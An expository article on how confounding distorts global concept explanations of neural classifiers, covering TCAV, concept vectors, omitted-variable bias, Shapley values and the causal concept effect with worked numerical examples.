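# Confounding in Global Concept Explanations, and the Use of Causal Concept Metrics Alongside Other Methods

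## Concepts, global explanations and the TCAV score

A global concept explanation describes how much a property that people can name, such as "striped", "red" or "patient sex", matters to a classifier across a whole class of inputs or a whole dataset. Researchers compute these explanations after training to find out what a neural network's output depends on without reading its millions of internal numbers. A known weakness of these explanations is confounding, in which a concept can score highly because it often occurs with something else that the classifier does depend on.

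Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) illustrated the problem with cars and bicycles in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. Suppose that the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in a classifier's training images, but that the images are diverse enough, and the classifier powerful enough, for it to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Editing the cars out of the bicycle images would hardly change the score for "bicycle", yet many explanation methods would give "car" as a reason for the classification. "Car" would then be a false positive, a concept that an explanation marks as important although the model does not depend on it. An auditor who trusted the explanation would try to fix a fault that the classifier does not have.

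### Classifiers, activations and concepts

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a score for each class. A neural network computes these scores through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into a new list of numbers, called its activations. Splitting the network at any layer gives a lower part f, which turns the input x into activations f(x), and an upper part h, which turns those activations into class scores, where hₖ is the score for class k. If the layer has m units, f(x) is a list of m numbers, or equivalently a point in m-dimensional space.

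A concept is any property that a person can name and label in an input, such as a colour, an object, a tone of writing or a patient's sex. Goyal and colleagues also count "night time" and brightness above some threshold. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define a concept by a collection of examples. An analyst interested in "curly" collects pictures of curly hairstyles and curly textures. The network need not have had a label for the concept during training, and the collection can be small. Thirty pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough for Kim and colleagues to find that "arms" mattered to a network's "dumbbell" class.

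Saliency maps, the older alternative, highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) note in *Explaining Explainability* that even a faithful map shows only which part of the image a model relied on, not what it used there. A bright patch over a skin lesion could mean the model used the lesion's colour, its border, or a surgeon's pen mark beside it.

### Global and local explanations

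A saliency map is also a local explanation, meaning that it concerns a single input. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of explaining why a particular loan application was rejected. Their example of a global explanation is knowing which features govern galaxy formation in general. They suggest that global explanations matter most when the goal is to gain scientific understanding or detect bias. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, give a medical example, contrasting why one patient received a diagnosis with why a set of patients received it in general.

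According to *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of explanation methods for language models, customers and physicians need local explanations because they deal with individual decisions, while business decision-makers and scientists generally prefer global ones. Goyal and colleagues consider global explanations more informative for judging a model's overall robustness and deciding whether to deploy it. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a certified network whose melanoma scores rose when there was surgical ink on the skin. Its specificity, the share of harmless lesions that it correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. The ink had become a shortcut, a concept that a model relies on because it predicts the label in the training data, though the model should not use it. A global explanation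 ought to reveal such a dependence before anyone uses the model on patients.

The TCAV score can also help with debugging. Kim and colleagues examined a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a scale from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm typical of a higher grade had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight for grade 1.

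A global explanation summarizes a model's behavior over a dataset, in which two concepts could tend to occur together. When a method explains the output for one fixed image, the pixels fully determine that output, so there is no set of images in which this could happen. Goyal and colleagues therefore regard global methods as much more vulnerable to confounding, though they acknowledge that it may also affect local methods that alter pixels using a model learned from data.

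### How TCAV works

The best-known global concept method is TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which Kim and colleagues introduced. Their standard example is whether the concept "striped" matters to a network's "zebra" class. The analyst needs three sets of images: examples of the concept (striped objects of any kind), images for contrast (usually random photographs), and examples of the class (zebras).

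The analyst first chooses a layer, runs the striped and the random images through the network up to that layer, and records the activations. Each image is now a point in the layer's activation space. The analyst then trains a linear classifier, separate from the network under study, to find a flat boundary between the striped images and the random ones. The separation is seldom perfect; Nicolson and colleagues put the usual accuracy at 80 to 95%. The concept vector v, also called a concept activation vector (CAV), is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

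At this point the analyst knows only that "striped" can be read off from the layer's activations. The accuracy of the linear classifier indicates whether the network encodes a concept, but finding out whether the prediction uses that concept takes a further measurement (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026, *α-TCAV*). *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reports the objection that a classifier trained separately on a network's activations may detect a mere correlation between activations and concept, which the network itself does not use.

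The further measurement is a directional derivative. For each zebra image x, the analyst asks how the zebra score would change if the activations moved a very small distance along the concept vector:

S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇hₖ lists, for every unit in the layer, how fast the class score rises as that unit's activation rises. Multiplying it by v unit by unit and adding the products gives the rate of change in the direction of the concept. In a layer with two units, if the zebra score rises at a rate of 2 with the first activation and falls at a rate of 1 with the second, the gradient is (2, −1). With a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), S(x) = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. This is positive, so for this zebra a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score.

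The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive:

TCAV = (number of images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images of class k)

If 80 zebra images out of 100 have a positive derivative, the score is 0.8.

Any two groups of images will yield a vector, even two random groups, so Kim and colleagues finish with a significance test. They repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images as the contrast each time. They then run a two-sided t-test of whether the scores differ from 0.5, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ significantly. In one layer of the image network GoogleNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

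Schrouff and colleagues note that the test in the TCAV paper compares the scores with the fixed value 0.5, whereas the accompanying code compares them with the scores of random vectors, which come from training the linear classifier on random images alone. The comparison with random vectors is the better safeguard because it measures what scores chance produces in the network being studied. Nicolson and colleagues use it with 30 vectors per concept and a threshold of p < 0.01, but find that the random vectors' mean score is often very close to 0.5.

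Both versions of the test guard against noise but don't check what else the concept images have in common, so a concept that reliably appears with the class can pass.

### Reading the score

A TCAV score of 0.5 is the value to expect by chance, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) note in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, because a random direction is as likely to raise the class output as to lower it. It therefore does not mean "moderately important", as it might on a measure that starts at zero. A score near 1 indicates a mostly positive influence on the class. A score near 0 usually indicates a mostly negative one, but it can also result from derivatives of exactly zero, which the formula treats like negative ones, as Schnoor and colleagues observe.

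The score counts only the signs of derivatives, so it also doesn't measure effect size. A derivative of 0.004 adds as much to the count as a derivative of 4. Kim and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that a different measure could take the magnitudes into account. Even the magnitudes would not show how much a concept contributes to a decision, because a derivative describes only a tiny step. In an example from Schrouff and colleagues, two predictions have the same high derivative, but moving further towards the concept might raise one from 0.9 to 0.92 and the other from 0.1 to 0.9.

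Counting signs also pushes scores to the extremes. When Rahman and colleagues ran TCAV with the default settings in Captum, a widely used software library, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. This can happen when the part of the network above the chosen layer is linear, as it is just before the network's final scores, because the gradient is then the same for every image. All the images have the same sign, so the score must be 0 or 1, and even a score of 1.0 may reflect only a weak effect.

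Scores can also vary between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that an analyst may get 0.7 with one set of random images and 0.5 with another, and so reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. They prove that the variance of the concept vector shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The score does not necessarily stabilize in the same way, because an image whose derivative is at zero can switch between being counted and not counted, however precise the vector becomes. Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing the all-or-nothing count with a smooth one, in which a derivative near zero counts as about one half. This makes borderline scores steadier but does not address confounding, which would remain even without random variation.

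### Confounding and intervention

The textbook chapter *Causal Bayes Nets and the Do-Operator* introduces confounding with the example of yellow teeth and lung cancer. People with yellow teeth have a higher rate of lung cancer because the two share a common cause, smoking, which stains teeth and causes cancer, and not because yellow teeth cause cancer.

A hypothetical group of 1,000 people shows how large the illusion can be. Of the 500 smokers, 300 have yellow teeth, as do 50 of the 500 non-smokers. Lung cancer develops in 10% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers, regardless of tooth colour. There are then 31 cases among the 350 people with yellow teeth (about 9%) and 29 among the other 650 (about 4.5%), so yellow teeth seem to double the risk. But there would still be 60 cases in total if a dentist whitened or stained everybody's teeth, because tooth colour has no effect on the risk.

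The first comparison selects people by the tooth colour they already have, so the groups also differ in smoking. The dentist intervenes by setting the colour, so smoking no longer influences it and the link that produced the association is gone. Gutmann (2025), in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, describes this as surgery on a diagram of causes, in which setting a variable to a value removes every arrow that leads into it. The usual notation is the do-operator, where do(C = 1) means "set C to 1", not "pick the cases where C happens to be 1".

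The car and bicycle example has the same structure. An analyst who compares the bicycle score on images with and without cars is selecting cases. The images with cars contain more bicycles, so their average score is higher and "car" seems to matter. Editing the cars out of the images while leaving everything else unchanged is an intervention, and it would barely change the score. Goyal and colleagues measure a concept's importance by the average change under such interventions, which they call the causal concept effect.

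TCAV falls somewhere between the two. Moving the activations along a vector is a sort of intervention, but the vector comes from comparing selected images, so its direction can also reflect whatever accompanies the concept in those images. Rahman and colleagues class TCAV among the methods that measure association.

### Training data and audit dataset

In the bicycle example, the 0.8 correlation was in the training data. An explanation also needs its own labelled examples, called the audit dataset (or, in many papers, the probe dataset), and these images are often different from the training images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, note that the choice of audit dataset has depended almost entirely on which datasets happen to have concept labels.

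The choice of image collection can greatly change the explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene-recognition network twice, using two public image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. With a simple method that fits the network's predictions to the concept labels, the main concepts for the hockey arena class were "grandstand", "goal", "ice-rink" and "scoreboard" on ADE20k, and "plaything" and "road" on Pascal. They also trained concept vectors for the same 32 concepts on each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. They suspect the reason is that the collections differ in content. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

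A correlation in the training data and a correlation in the audit dataset can lead to different errors. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, separated the two in an experiment with skin-cancer classifiers. They inserted an artificial microscope-lens mark into melanoma images and trained a series of networks, varying the share of marked melanomas from 0% to 90%. Networks trained with a higher share relied more on the mark. The training correlation had created a real shortcut, so an explanation that gave the mark a high score would have been right.

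Rane and colleagues then took the network that had been trained without the mark and audited it on a series of datasets in which the correlation between the mark and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. This network could not have learned to rely on the mark, so the correct score for the mark was zero on every dataset. A linear probe, which scores a concept by how well a simple classifier can read it from the activations, gave the mark a growing share of the total importance, up to 12% across 18 concepts and classes. Two scores based on concept vectors stayed high and fluctuated.

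Ramaswamy and colleagues sensibly advise choosing an audit dataset that resembles the training data, since an explanation computed on unfamiliar images may be a poor guide to how the model behaves on familiar ones. But such a dataset will tend to have the same correlations as the training data. If cars accompany bicycles in both, we would expect a high score for "car" if the classifier relies on cars, but a confounded method would also return a high score if it does not.

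## How a dataset average credits a concept the model ignores

Goyal and colleagues use pictures of coloured bars as a test case. The pictures are simple enough to show in exact numbers how a concept can score highly without having any effect. Each contains one bar, either horizontal or vertical and either red or green. The orientation is the class and the colour is the concept. A perfect classifier would return 1 for every horizontal bar and 0 for every vertical one, whatever the colour. Repainting a bar would never change the output, so the correct score for "red" is zero.

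Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define this sort of irrelevance in *Null importance* without reference to any data. A prediction function ignores a feature if it gives the same output for any two inputs that differ only in that feature. By this definition, changing the collection of pictures cannot make colour relevant to the bar classifier, but it can change the scores that an analyst calculates from the pictures.

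### Comparing images with and without the concept

The simplest of these scores is the conditional difference, which Goyal and colleagues call ConExp and use as a non-causal baseline. It is the classifier's mean output on images with the concept minus its mean output on images without it:

ConExp = E[f(x) | C = 1] − E[f(x) | C = 0]

Here f(x) is the classifier's output for image x, E is an average, and C = 1 means that the bar is red. The symbol | means "among images where", so the formula selects images by colour and doesn't repaint any.

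A dataset has 100 horizontal and 100 vertical bars; 60 of the horizontal and 40 of the vertical ones are red, and the rest are green. The model outputs 1 for horizontal bars and 0 for vertical ones. Its mean output is therefore 0.6 on the 100 red bars, 60 of which are horizontal, and 0.4 on the 100 green bars, 40 of which are horizontal. The conditional difference is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20, although colour has no effect on the output. If 90% of the horizontal and 10% of the vertical bars are red, the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80.

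More data would not help, because a million pictures in the same proportions would still give 0.20, only with a smaller margin of error. Raskutti and colleagues point out more generally that an importance score can be stable and still measure the wrong kind of relevance.

The conditional difference also misleads when the classifier does use the concept, because it is the sum of two quantities:

- the effect of the colour: the mean output on the red bars, minus the mean output on the same bars repainted green;
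- the difference between the groups: the mean output on the red bars repainted green, minus the mean output on the bars that were green already.

For the colour-blind classifier, the effect is 0 and the group difference is 0.20. Confounding can also cancel out a real effect. Suppose another classifier gives 0.8 to green horizontal bars, 0.7 to red horizontal ones, 0.3 to green vertical ones and 0.2 to red vertical ones. Painting any green bar red lowers its score by 0.1, but in the 60/40 data the mean output is 0.50 for both colours, so the group difference is zero.

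Statisticians see the same problem in plots that show how a model's predictions vary with one predictor. Marginal plots average the predictions over cases that share a value of that predictor. Apley (2016) warns in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* that these plots are substantially biased when predictors depend on each other.

Random assignment would solve this problem. Raskutti and colleagues prove that having no association is equivalent to having no causal effect when the feature is assigned at random and every value under study can occur. If the colour of each bar had been chosen at random, red and green bars would be horizontal about equally often, and the conditional difference would be close to zero. But whether a street photograph contains a car is not decided at random.

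The figure of 0.20 is evidence that red bars tend to get higher scores, but not that the classifier uses colour. The association still matters in some settings. Raskutti and colleagues point to two standards of fairness. Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex, while counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute would not change the predictions. If colour is the protected attribute, the bar classifier violates demographic parity but satisfies counterfactual fairness.

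### Concept vectors that point partly towards another concept

TCAV uses the gradient of the class score instead of comparing outputs between groups. Rane and colleagues note that a concept the model does not use should therefore get a low score. This no longer holds if the concept vector points partly towards something the model does use.

A hypothetical network with two activations is enough to show this. The orientation activation is +1 for horizontal bars and −1 for vertical ones, and the colour activation is +1 for red and −1 for green. The score for the class "horizontal" equals the orientation activation, so colour has no effect on it and the gradient is (1, 0) for every image.

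The vector for "red" is calculated from the mean activations of the red bars minus those of the green bars. In the 60/40 data, the mean orientation activation is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 for the red bars and −0.2 for the green bars. The mean colour activations are 1 and −1. The difference is (0.4, 2), and dividing it by its length of about 2.04 gives the concept vector v ≈ (0.20, 0.98).

A step along this vector is mostly a step towards red, but it is also a small step towards horizontal. The derivative is S(x) = 1 × 0.20 + 0 × 0.98 = 0.20 for every image. Every derivative is positive, so the TCAV score of "red" for the class "horizontal" is 1.0, the highest possible. The size of the orientation part makes no difference to the score, as long as it is positive:

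| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | Conditional difference | Orientation part of the vector | TCAV score for "horizontal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 (no derivative is positive) |
| 51% / 49% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1.0 |

With balanced examples the orientation part vanishes, though in practice chance would tilt the vector slightly one way or the other, and the score would be 1.0 in some runs and 0.0 in others. The significance test can detect this inconsistency, but not the tilt in the 60/40 data, which has the same direction in nearly every run if the example sets are large. The smooth count in *α-TCAV* would move the score for the 51/49 data close to one half, but the derivative of 0.62 in the 90/10 data would still look like a substantial effect.

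One could object that the mean difference is a crude way to find a concept vector. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original TCAV code trains a linear support vector machine by default, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. This would work well in the two-activation network. The colour activation separates red from green perfectly, so the widest margin gives the vector (0, 1), with no orientation part.

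Real activations are noisier, though, and noise brings the orientation part back. Suppose the colour activation varies so much that it alone separates red from green only 84% of the time, which is within the usual range for concept vectors. Orientation then becomes a useful clue, because the odds that a horizontal bar is red are 3 to 2. With normally distributed noise, the best linear classifier puts a weight of ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41 on orientation for every 2 on colour, so the orientation part of the vector is again about 0.20. Penalties on large weights, common in training such classifiers, can have a similar effect. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors* that ridge regression, a linear method with such a penalty, gives almost the same direction as the mean difference when the penalty is large.

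Schnoor and colleagues warn that concept vectors can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of images without the concept, and they exploit this in an attack that pushes TCAV scores towards 0 or 1. In the two-activation example, if the network and the red bars stay the same but 70% of the green bars are horizontal, the mean orientation activation of the green bars becomes 0.4. The difference is then (−0.2, 2), and the TCAV score drops from 1.0 to 0.0.

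*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) recommends taking all the examples from a single class, because otherwise the vector for a concept correlated with the class points towards a mixture of that concept and the concepts that define the class. This works in the two-activation network. Red and green horizontal bars both have an orientation activation of 1, so the difference is (0, 2) even if the colours are unevenly distributed.

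However, this method removes only differences between the classes. If red horizontal bars also tended to be longer than green ones, the vector would include length. The method also requires images of one class both with and without the concept, which an analyst who collects striped objects of every kind from a search engine may not have.

Kim and colleagues describe a simple way to look for such mixtures. They trained a vector for the concept "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes. They suggest that pinstripes may relate to the suits and ties that CEOs wear. If a class score depended on pinstripes, "CEO" could get credit for that dependence.

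### Concepts that nobody labelled

An analyst with orientation labels can easily correct the conditional difference for the bars by comparing colours within each orientation. The mean output is 1 for both red and green horizontal bars, and 0 for both red and green vertical bars. The difference between colours is therefore zero within each orientation, and so is the average of the two differences. Without those labels, the score for colour still includes the influence of orientation.

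Regression gives a general formula for this error. Suppose a model's output is β₁C₁ + β₂C₂, where C₁ is a labelled concept and C₂ is a relevant one that nobody labelled. A regression of the output on C₁ alone estimates the weight of C₁ as

β₁ + β₂δ

where δ is the share of images with C₂ among those that have C₁, minus its share among those that do not. *Long Story Short* (2021) calls the regression without the missing variable "short" and the one that includes it "long". The gap between the two weights, here β₂δ, is the omitted-variable bias. For the bars, with colour as C₁ and orientation as C₂, β₁ = 0, β₂ = 1 and δ = 0.6 − 0.4, which again gives 0.20. The conditional difference is thus a short regression that leaves out every concept except one. Rane and colleagues blame the same bias for the false positives of methods that score concepts one at a time.

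Labelling a few more concepts may not remove the error. Suppose an analyst has labelled cars and bicycles in street photographs. The "bicycle" classifier ignores cars, but its score is 0.5 higher when a road is visible. Roads appear in 90% of the pictures with cars and 30% of those without, whether or not there is a bicycle. The estimated weight of "car" will be 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.30, even after controlling for bicycles.

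*MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024) describes this as an open path in a causal diagram. The state of the world affects both the labelled concept and the unlabelled one, and the unlabelled one affects the input and, through it, the output. Controlling for all the other labelled concepts does not close that path.

Gao and Chen also tested what happens when labels are missing. They used restaurant reviews labeled for food, service, ambiance and noise, along with versions that people had rewritten to change one of these. They then used a regression on the labels to estimate how such changes affected a classifier based on the language model BERT. The average error was 1.10 when one of the four labels was hidden and 1.29 when two were. These figures do not isolate confounding, because the method subtracts the classifier's actual output from the regression's prediction, and a regression that fits less well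 will also have a larger error.

Their own method adds variables derived from the text that are uncorrelated with the labelled concepts, and its error with two hidden labels was only 1.02. But adding such variables to a least-squares regression does not change the weights of the labelled concepts. In the street example, "car" would keep its weight of 0.30. So the improvement probably comes from predicting the output better rather than from removing the bias.

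*Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) instead uses a two-stage regression, borrowed from instrumental-variable research in statistics, to remove confounding information from the concepts. The paper reports that this works even with an incomplete set of concepts.

Goyal and colleagues admit that an analyst cannot guarantee having controlled for every relevant concept, but they believe that controlling for some is usually better than controlling for none. It can be worse when biases offset each other. For example, if missing labels for roads add 0.30 to the weight of "car" and missing labels for trees subtract 0.25, the total error is 0.05. Labelling only the trees raises the error to 0.30.

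Complete labelling is also hard to achieve. Rane and colleagues used 30 concepts and people's actual ages to explain the predictions of a network that estimates age from brain scans. About 22% of the variance in those predictions remained unexplained, which could reflect missing concepts, relationships that a linear method cannot capture, or both.

### Are local explanations immune?

Goyal and colleagues argue that most local methods escape confounding because an image's pixels fully determine the output. This is sound for individual pixels, since an analyst can change one pixel and run the classifier again without using any other image. Raskutti and colleagues state the corresponding rule for derivatives, which is that if a function ignores an input everywhere, its derivative with respect to that input is zero at every point. A map of pixel gradients therefore assigns zero to an ignored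 pixel, however closely that pixel is correlated with others. But a zero derivative for one image does not prove that the model ignores the pixel in all images.

A concept rarely corresponds to a single pixel. The pixels of a bar, for example, carry both its colour and its orientation, so a saliency map cannot separate the two. To isolate colour, a method needs a way to represent or change it, which it often learns from other images.

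A concept vector is one such representation. In the two-activation network, the derivative along the vector for "red" should be zero, but it is 0.20 for every bar. Each derivative is a local explanation, so the error is present before TCAV counts the derivatives across the class. The error comes from the choice of concept examples, and the counting adds no further confounding. *ConEx* (2026) has the same risk because it uses mean-difference concept vectors to make saliency maps for individual images. If the example images for a concept have something else in common, the map for a single image can reflect that too.

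Averaging is not what goes wrong in the conditional difference either. Repaint each of the 200 bars, record the change in output, and the result is 200 zeros, whose average is zero. The conditional difference is wrong because it subtracts the outputs for one set of bars from those for another set with a different mix of orientations. An average over a dataset is safe if each number in it compares an image with an altered version of itself, and the alteration changes nothing but the concept. (Such an average can still hide opposite effects that cancel out.)

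Goyal and colleagues make an exception for local methods that alter pixels using a learned model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) analyses a simple case of this with Shapley values, which divide the credit for one prediction among the inputs. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. At each step it must fill in the inputs not yet revealed, drawing them either from cases that match those already revealed or from the whole dataset.

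For a red horizontal bar in the 60/40 data, the colour-blind classifier's output is 1 and its average output is 0.5, so the method divides the difference of 0.5 between orientation and colour. If it fills in missing inputs from matching cases, revealing "red" first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.6, because 60% of red bars are horizontal. Revealing "red" after the orientation adds nothing. Colour therefore gets the average of the two contributions, (0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.05, and orientation gets 0.45. In the 90/10 data, colour would get 0.20. In Janzing and colleagues' example, where the two inputs always have the same value, the ignored input gets a credit of 0.25 or −0.25.

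If the method fills in the hidden inputs from the whole dataset, revealing "red" leaves the expected output at 0.5 and colour gets zero credit. Janzing and colleagues favour this option because it corresponds to the do-operator, which sets one input and lets the others vary as they normally do. They stress that this requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world, because it only matters that a program's inputs cause its output.

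An image method can make the same error when explaining a single image. Suppose it keeps the car in a street photograph, blanks out everything else, and has a generative model fill in the gap. If the generative model was trained on photographs in which cars and bicycles appear together, it may often add a bicycle. The added bicycle raises the bicycle score, but the method credits the car for the increase.

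*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that some researchers welcome credit for indirect influence while others call it paradoxical. If a lender's model ignores ethnicity but uses postcode, an auditor may want to know that the two are related. The paper also notes a drawback of filling in from the whole dataset, which can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. If nearly all horizontal bars were red and nearly all vertical ones green, the classifier would have to score green horizontal bars, which it had hardly ever seen.

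Goyal and colleagues are therefore right that global scores that compare groups of images are open to confounding, unlike pixel gradients. But local explanations in terms of concepts can also be confounded whenever the method learns from other images how to represent a concept or fill in a picture. Repainting a single bar avoids confounding only if it leaves the bar's orientation unchanged. An editing model trained on the 60/40 pictures might turn some bars slightly towards the horizontal as it made them red, and the change in output would then include an effect of orientation.

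## Defining and estimating a concept's causal effect

Repainting a bar is simple, but most concepts are harder to change, and it isn't always obvious what should stay the same. Goyal and colleagues therefore define a concept's effect through a model of how images arise. A scene contains concepts C₁, …, Cₘ, such as a car or a bicycle. Everything else that shapes the picture, from the camera angle to the signal processing, counts as noise, ε. Two equations connect the scene to the classifier's output:

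I = g(C₁, …, Cₘ, ε)

output = f(I)

The function g turns a scene into an image I. For a photograph, g consists of the physical world and a camera, and nobody can write it down. The function f is the classifier, which the analyst can run on any image. Concepts may share causes, which is why cars and bicycles tend to appear together, but concepts can affect the classifier's output only through the image.

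The causal concept effect (CaCE) of a concept C is then

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

The causal concept effect (CaCE) is like the conditional difference, except that it is measured by intervening on the concept instead of selecting examples by it. It is an average treatment effect, with the concept as the treatment and the classifier's output as the outcome. For the colour-blind classifier and the 60/40 bars, the CaCE of colour is 0, although the conditional difference was 0.20.

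Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the same effect for a single input, the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE). Their inputs are restaurant reviews, and u stands for the circumstances behind a review x, such as who visited the restaurant and what happened there. Changing a concept from c to c′ has the effect

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

The definition uses an expectation because a diner could describe the same visit in many ways. In practice, Abraham and colleagues estimate each effect from one counterfactual pair, subtracting the output for the original review from the output for an edited version. Averaging these differences over a dataset estimates the CaCE.

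The definition extends to concepts with more than two values by comparing any value c with any other value c′. The food in a review can be good, bad or unmentioned, which gives six possible changes, each with its own effect. If the classifier has five classes, each effect is a list of five numbers. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, combine these effects into one importance score per concept by adding up the absolute values of the effects across classes and averaging the totals over the possible changes.

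### Which inputs, and what kind of change

A concept's average effect depends on which inputs the analyst averages over. Suppose a car raises a classifier's bicycle score by 0.2 when a road is visible and otherwise has no effect. Roads appear in 90% of the images with cars and 30% of those without, and a quarter of all images contain cars. The average effect is then 0.18 for images with cars and 0.06 for those without. For the whole dataset, it is 0.25 × 0.18 + 0.75 × 0.06 = 0.09.

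A concept's effect can be averaged over inputs that have the concept, inputs that lack it, or all inputs. These averages are called the average effect on the treated, on the untreated, and on everyone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, point out that there is no reason to expect the three to agree, so an analyst should choose the one that fits the question. Goyal and colleagues allow the average to be taken over any distribution of images, such as only those the classifier got wrong.

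The result also depends on how the analyst changes the concept. A classifier may react differently to a bicycle pasted into a photograph than to one drawn in by a generative model. When a language model edits text, the wording of the instruction matters. Reber and colleagues note that asking the model to make an answer "more helpful" is a different intervention from asking it to make the answer more helpful by adding relevant information. An effect of "helpfulness" is therefore hard to interpret without the instruction used to change it.

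### Total and direct effects

Changing one concept may also change others. Suppose an analyst wants to know how gender affects the score that a screening model gives a woman's CV. Changing her gender but keeping her education fixed gives the direct effect. Also changing her education to what it would have been if she were a man gives the total effect. Education is a mediator here, a variable through which gender affects the score.

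Toker and colleagues created artificial CVs for such cases using explicit rules, which they do not present as a true account of the labour market. Education, scored from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), is 0.4 times the sum of numerical codes for race, age and gender, plus noise, rounded to a whole number. For a Hispanic woman aged 33 to 44 with average noise, this gives 1.15, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing only gender to male gives 1.55, which rounds to 2, a master's.

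Suppose a screening model gives these scores to the possible versions of her CV:

| | Bachelor's degree | Master's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Man | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The total effect is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The direct effect is 0.05 if the degree stays a bachelor's and 0.15 if it stays a master's. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) explains that there is one such controlled direct effect for each value at which the mediator can be fixed.

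The indirect effect is the part that goes through education. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), which applies these definitions to generated images, calculates it by keeping the concept fixed and changing only the mediators. Here, that means comparing the woman with a master's to the woman with a bachelor's, which gives 0.10. Adding the direct effect of 0.05 gives 0.15 rather than the total of 0.25, because a master's raises the model's score more for men than for women. The two effects add up to the total if the direct effect uses a master's for both people (0.15 + 0.10), or if the indirect effect uses the man's scores (0.05 + 0.20).

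The direct effect shows whether a model itself responds to gender. If a model ignored gender but rewarded degrees, gender would have a direct effect of zero and a positive total effect. Changing gender would change the score under the dataset's rules, so the total effect would not be due to confounding. But an auditor would be wrong to take that effect as proof that the model uses gender. In Goyal and colleagues' diagram of cars and bicycles, no concept causes another, so total and direct effects are the same.

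### Exact intervention in generated data

An analyst who controls the process g can calculate the effect exactly. Goyal and colleagues draw each bar twice, once in each colour with everything else the same, and average the differences in the classifier's output.

Toker and colleagues do something similar with text. They record all the noise values when they generate a CV, so they can later change one concept, keep the noise the same, and recalculate every concept that depends on the changed one. The language model GPT-4o then writes a new CV from the updated concepts, using the same author profile and narrative outline as before and no random sampling. With random sampling, the second CV could have an entirely different story, which could account for the change in the score.

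These effects are exact only for this process. In one published example, the concept lists for two CVs differ only in socioeconomic status, which changes from low to medium. However, GPT-4o also wrote in the second CV that the applicant had led teams, a detail missing from the first. Since GPT-4o is part of the process g, any effect of that detail on the score counts as an effect of socioeconomic status.

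### The back-door formula

For photographs that already exist, an analyst can try to correct for the other concepts statistically. The back-door formula is

E[f(I) | do(C = c)] = Σₛ E[f(I) | C = c, S = s] · p(S = s)

S is the set of other relevant concepts, and s is one combination of their values. For each combination, the analyst takes the mean output on the images with S = s and C = c, and weights it by the share of the whole dataset that has S = s. In the bars example, this amounts to the earlier comparison of colours within each orientation. Horizontal bars get a weight of 0.5 for both colours, instead of 0.6 for red and 0.4 for green, which removes the error of 0.20.

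The formula is named after the back-door paths in causal diagrams. Such a path leads from the concept back to a common cause and then to the output. The formula is correct only if S blocks every back-door path, and one missing confounder, such as the unlabelled roads in the earlier street photographs, can leave a path open.

Adding every available concept to S is also unsafe. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* that S should contain confounders but not colliders, which are variables that both the concept and the outcome influence. S should contain mediators only if the analyst wants the direct effect.

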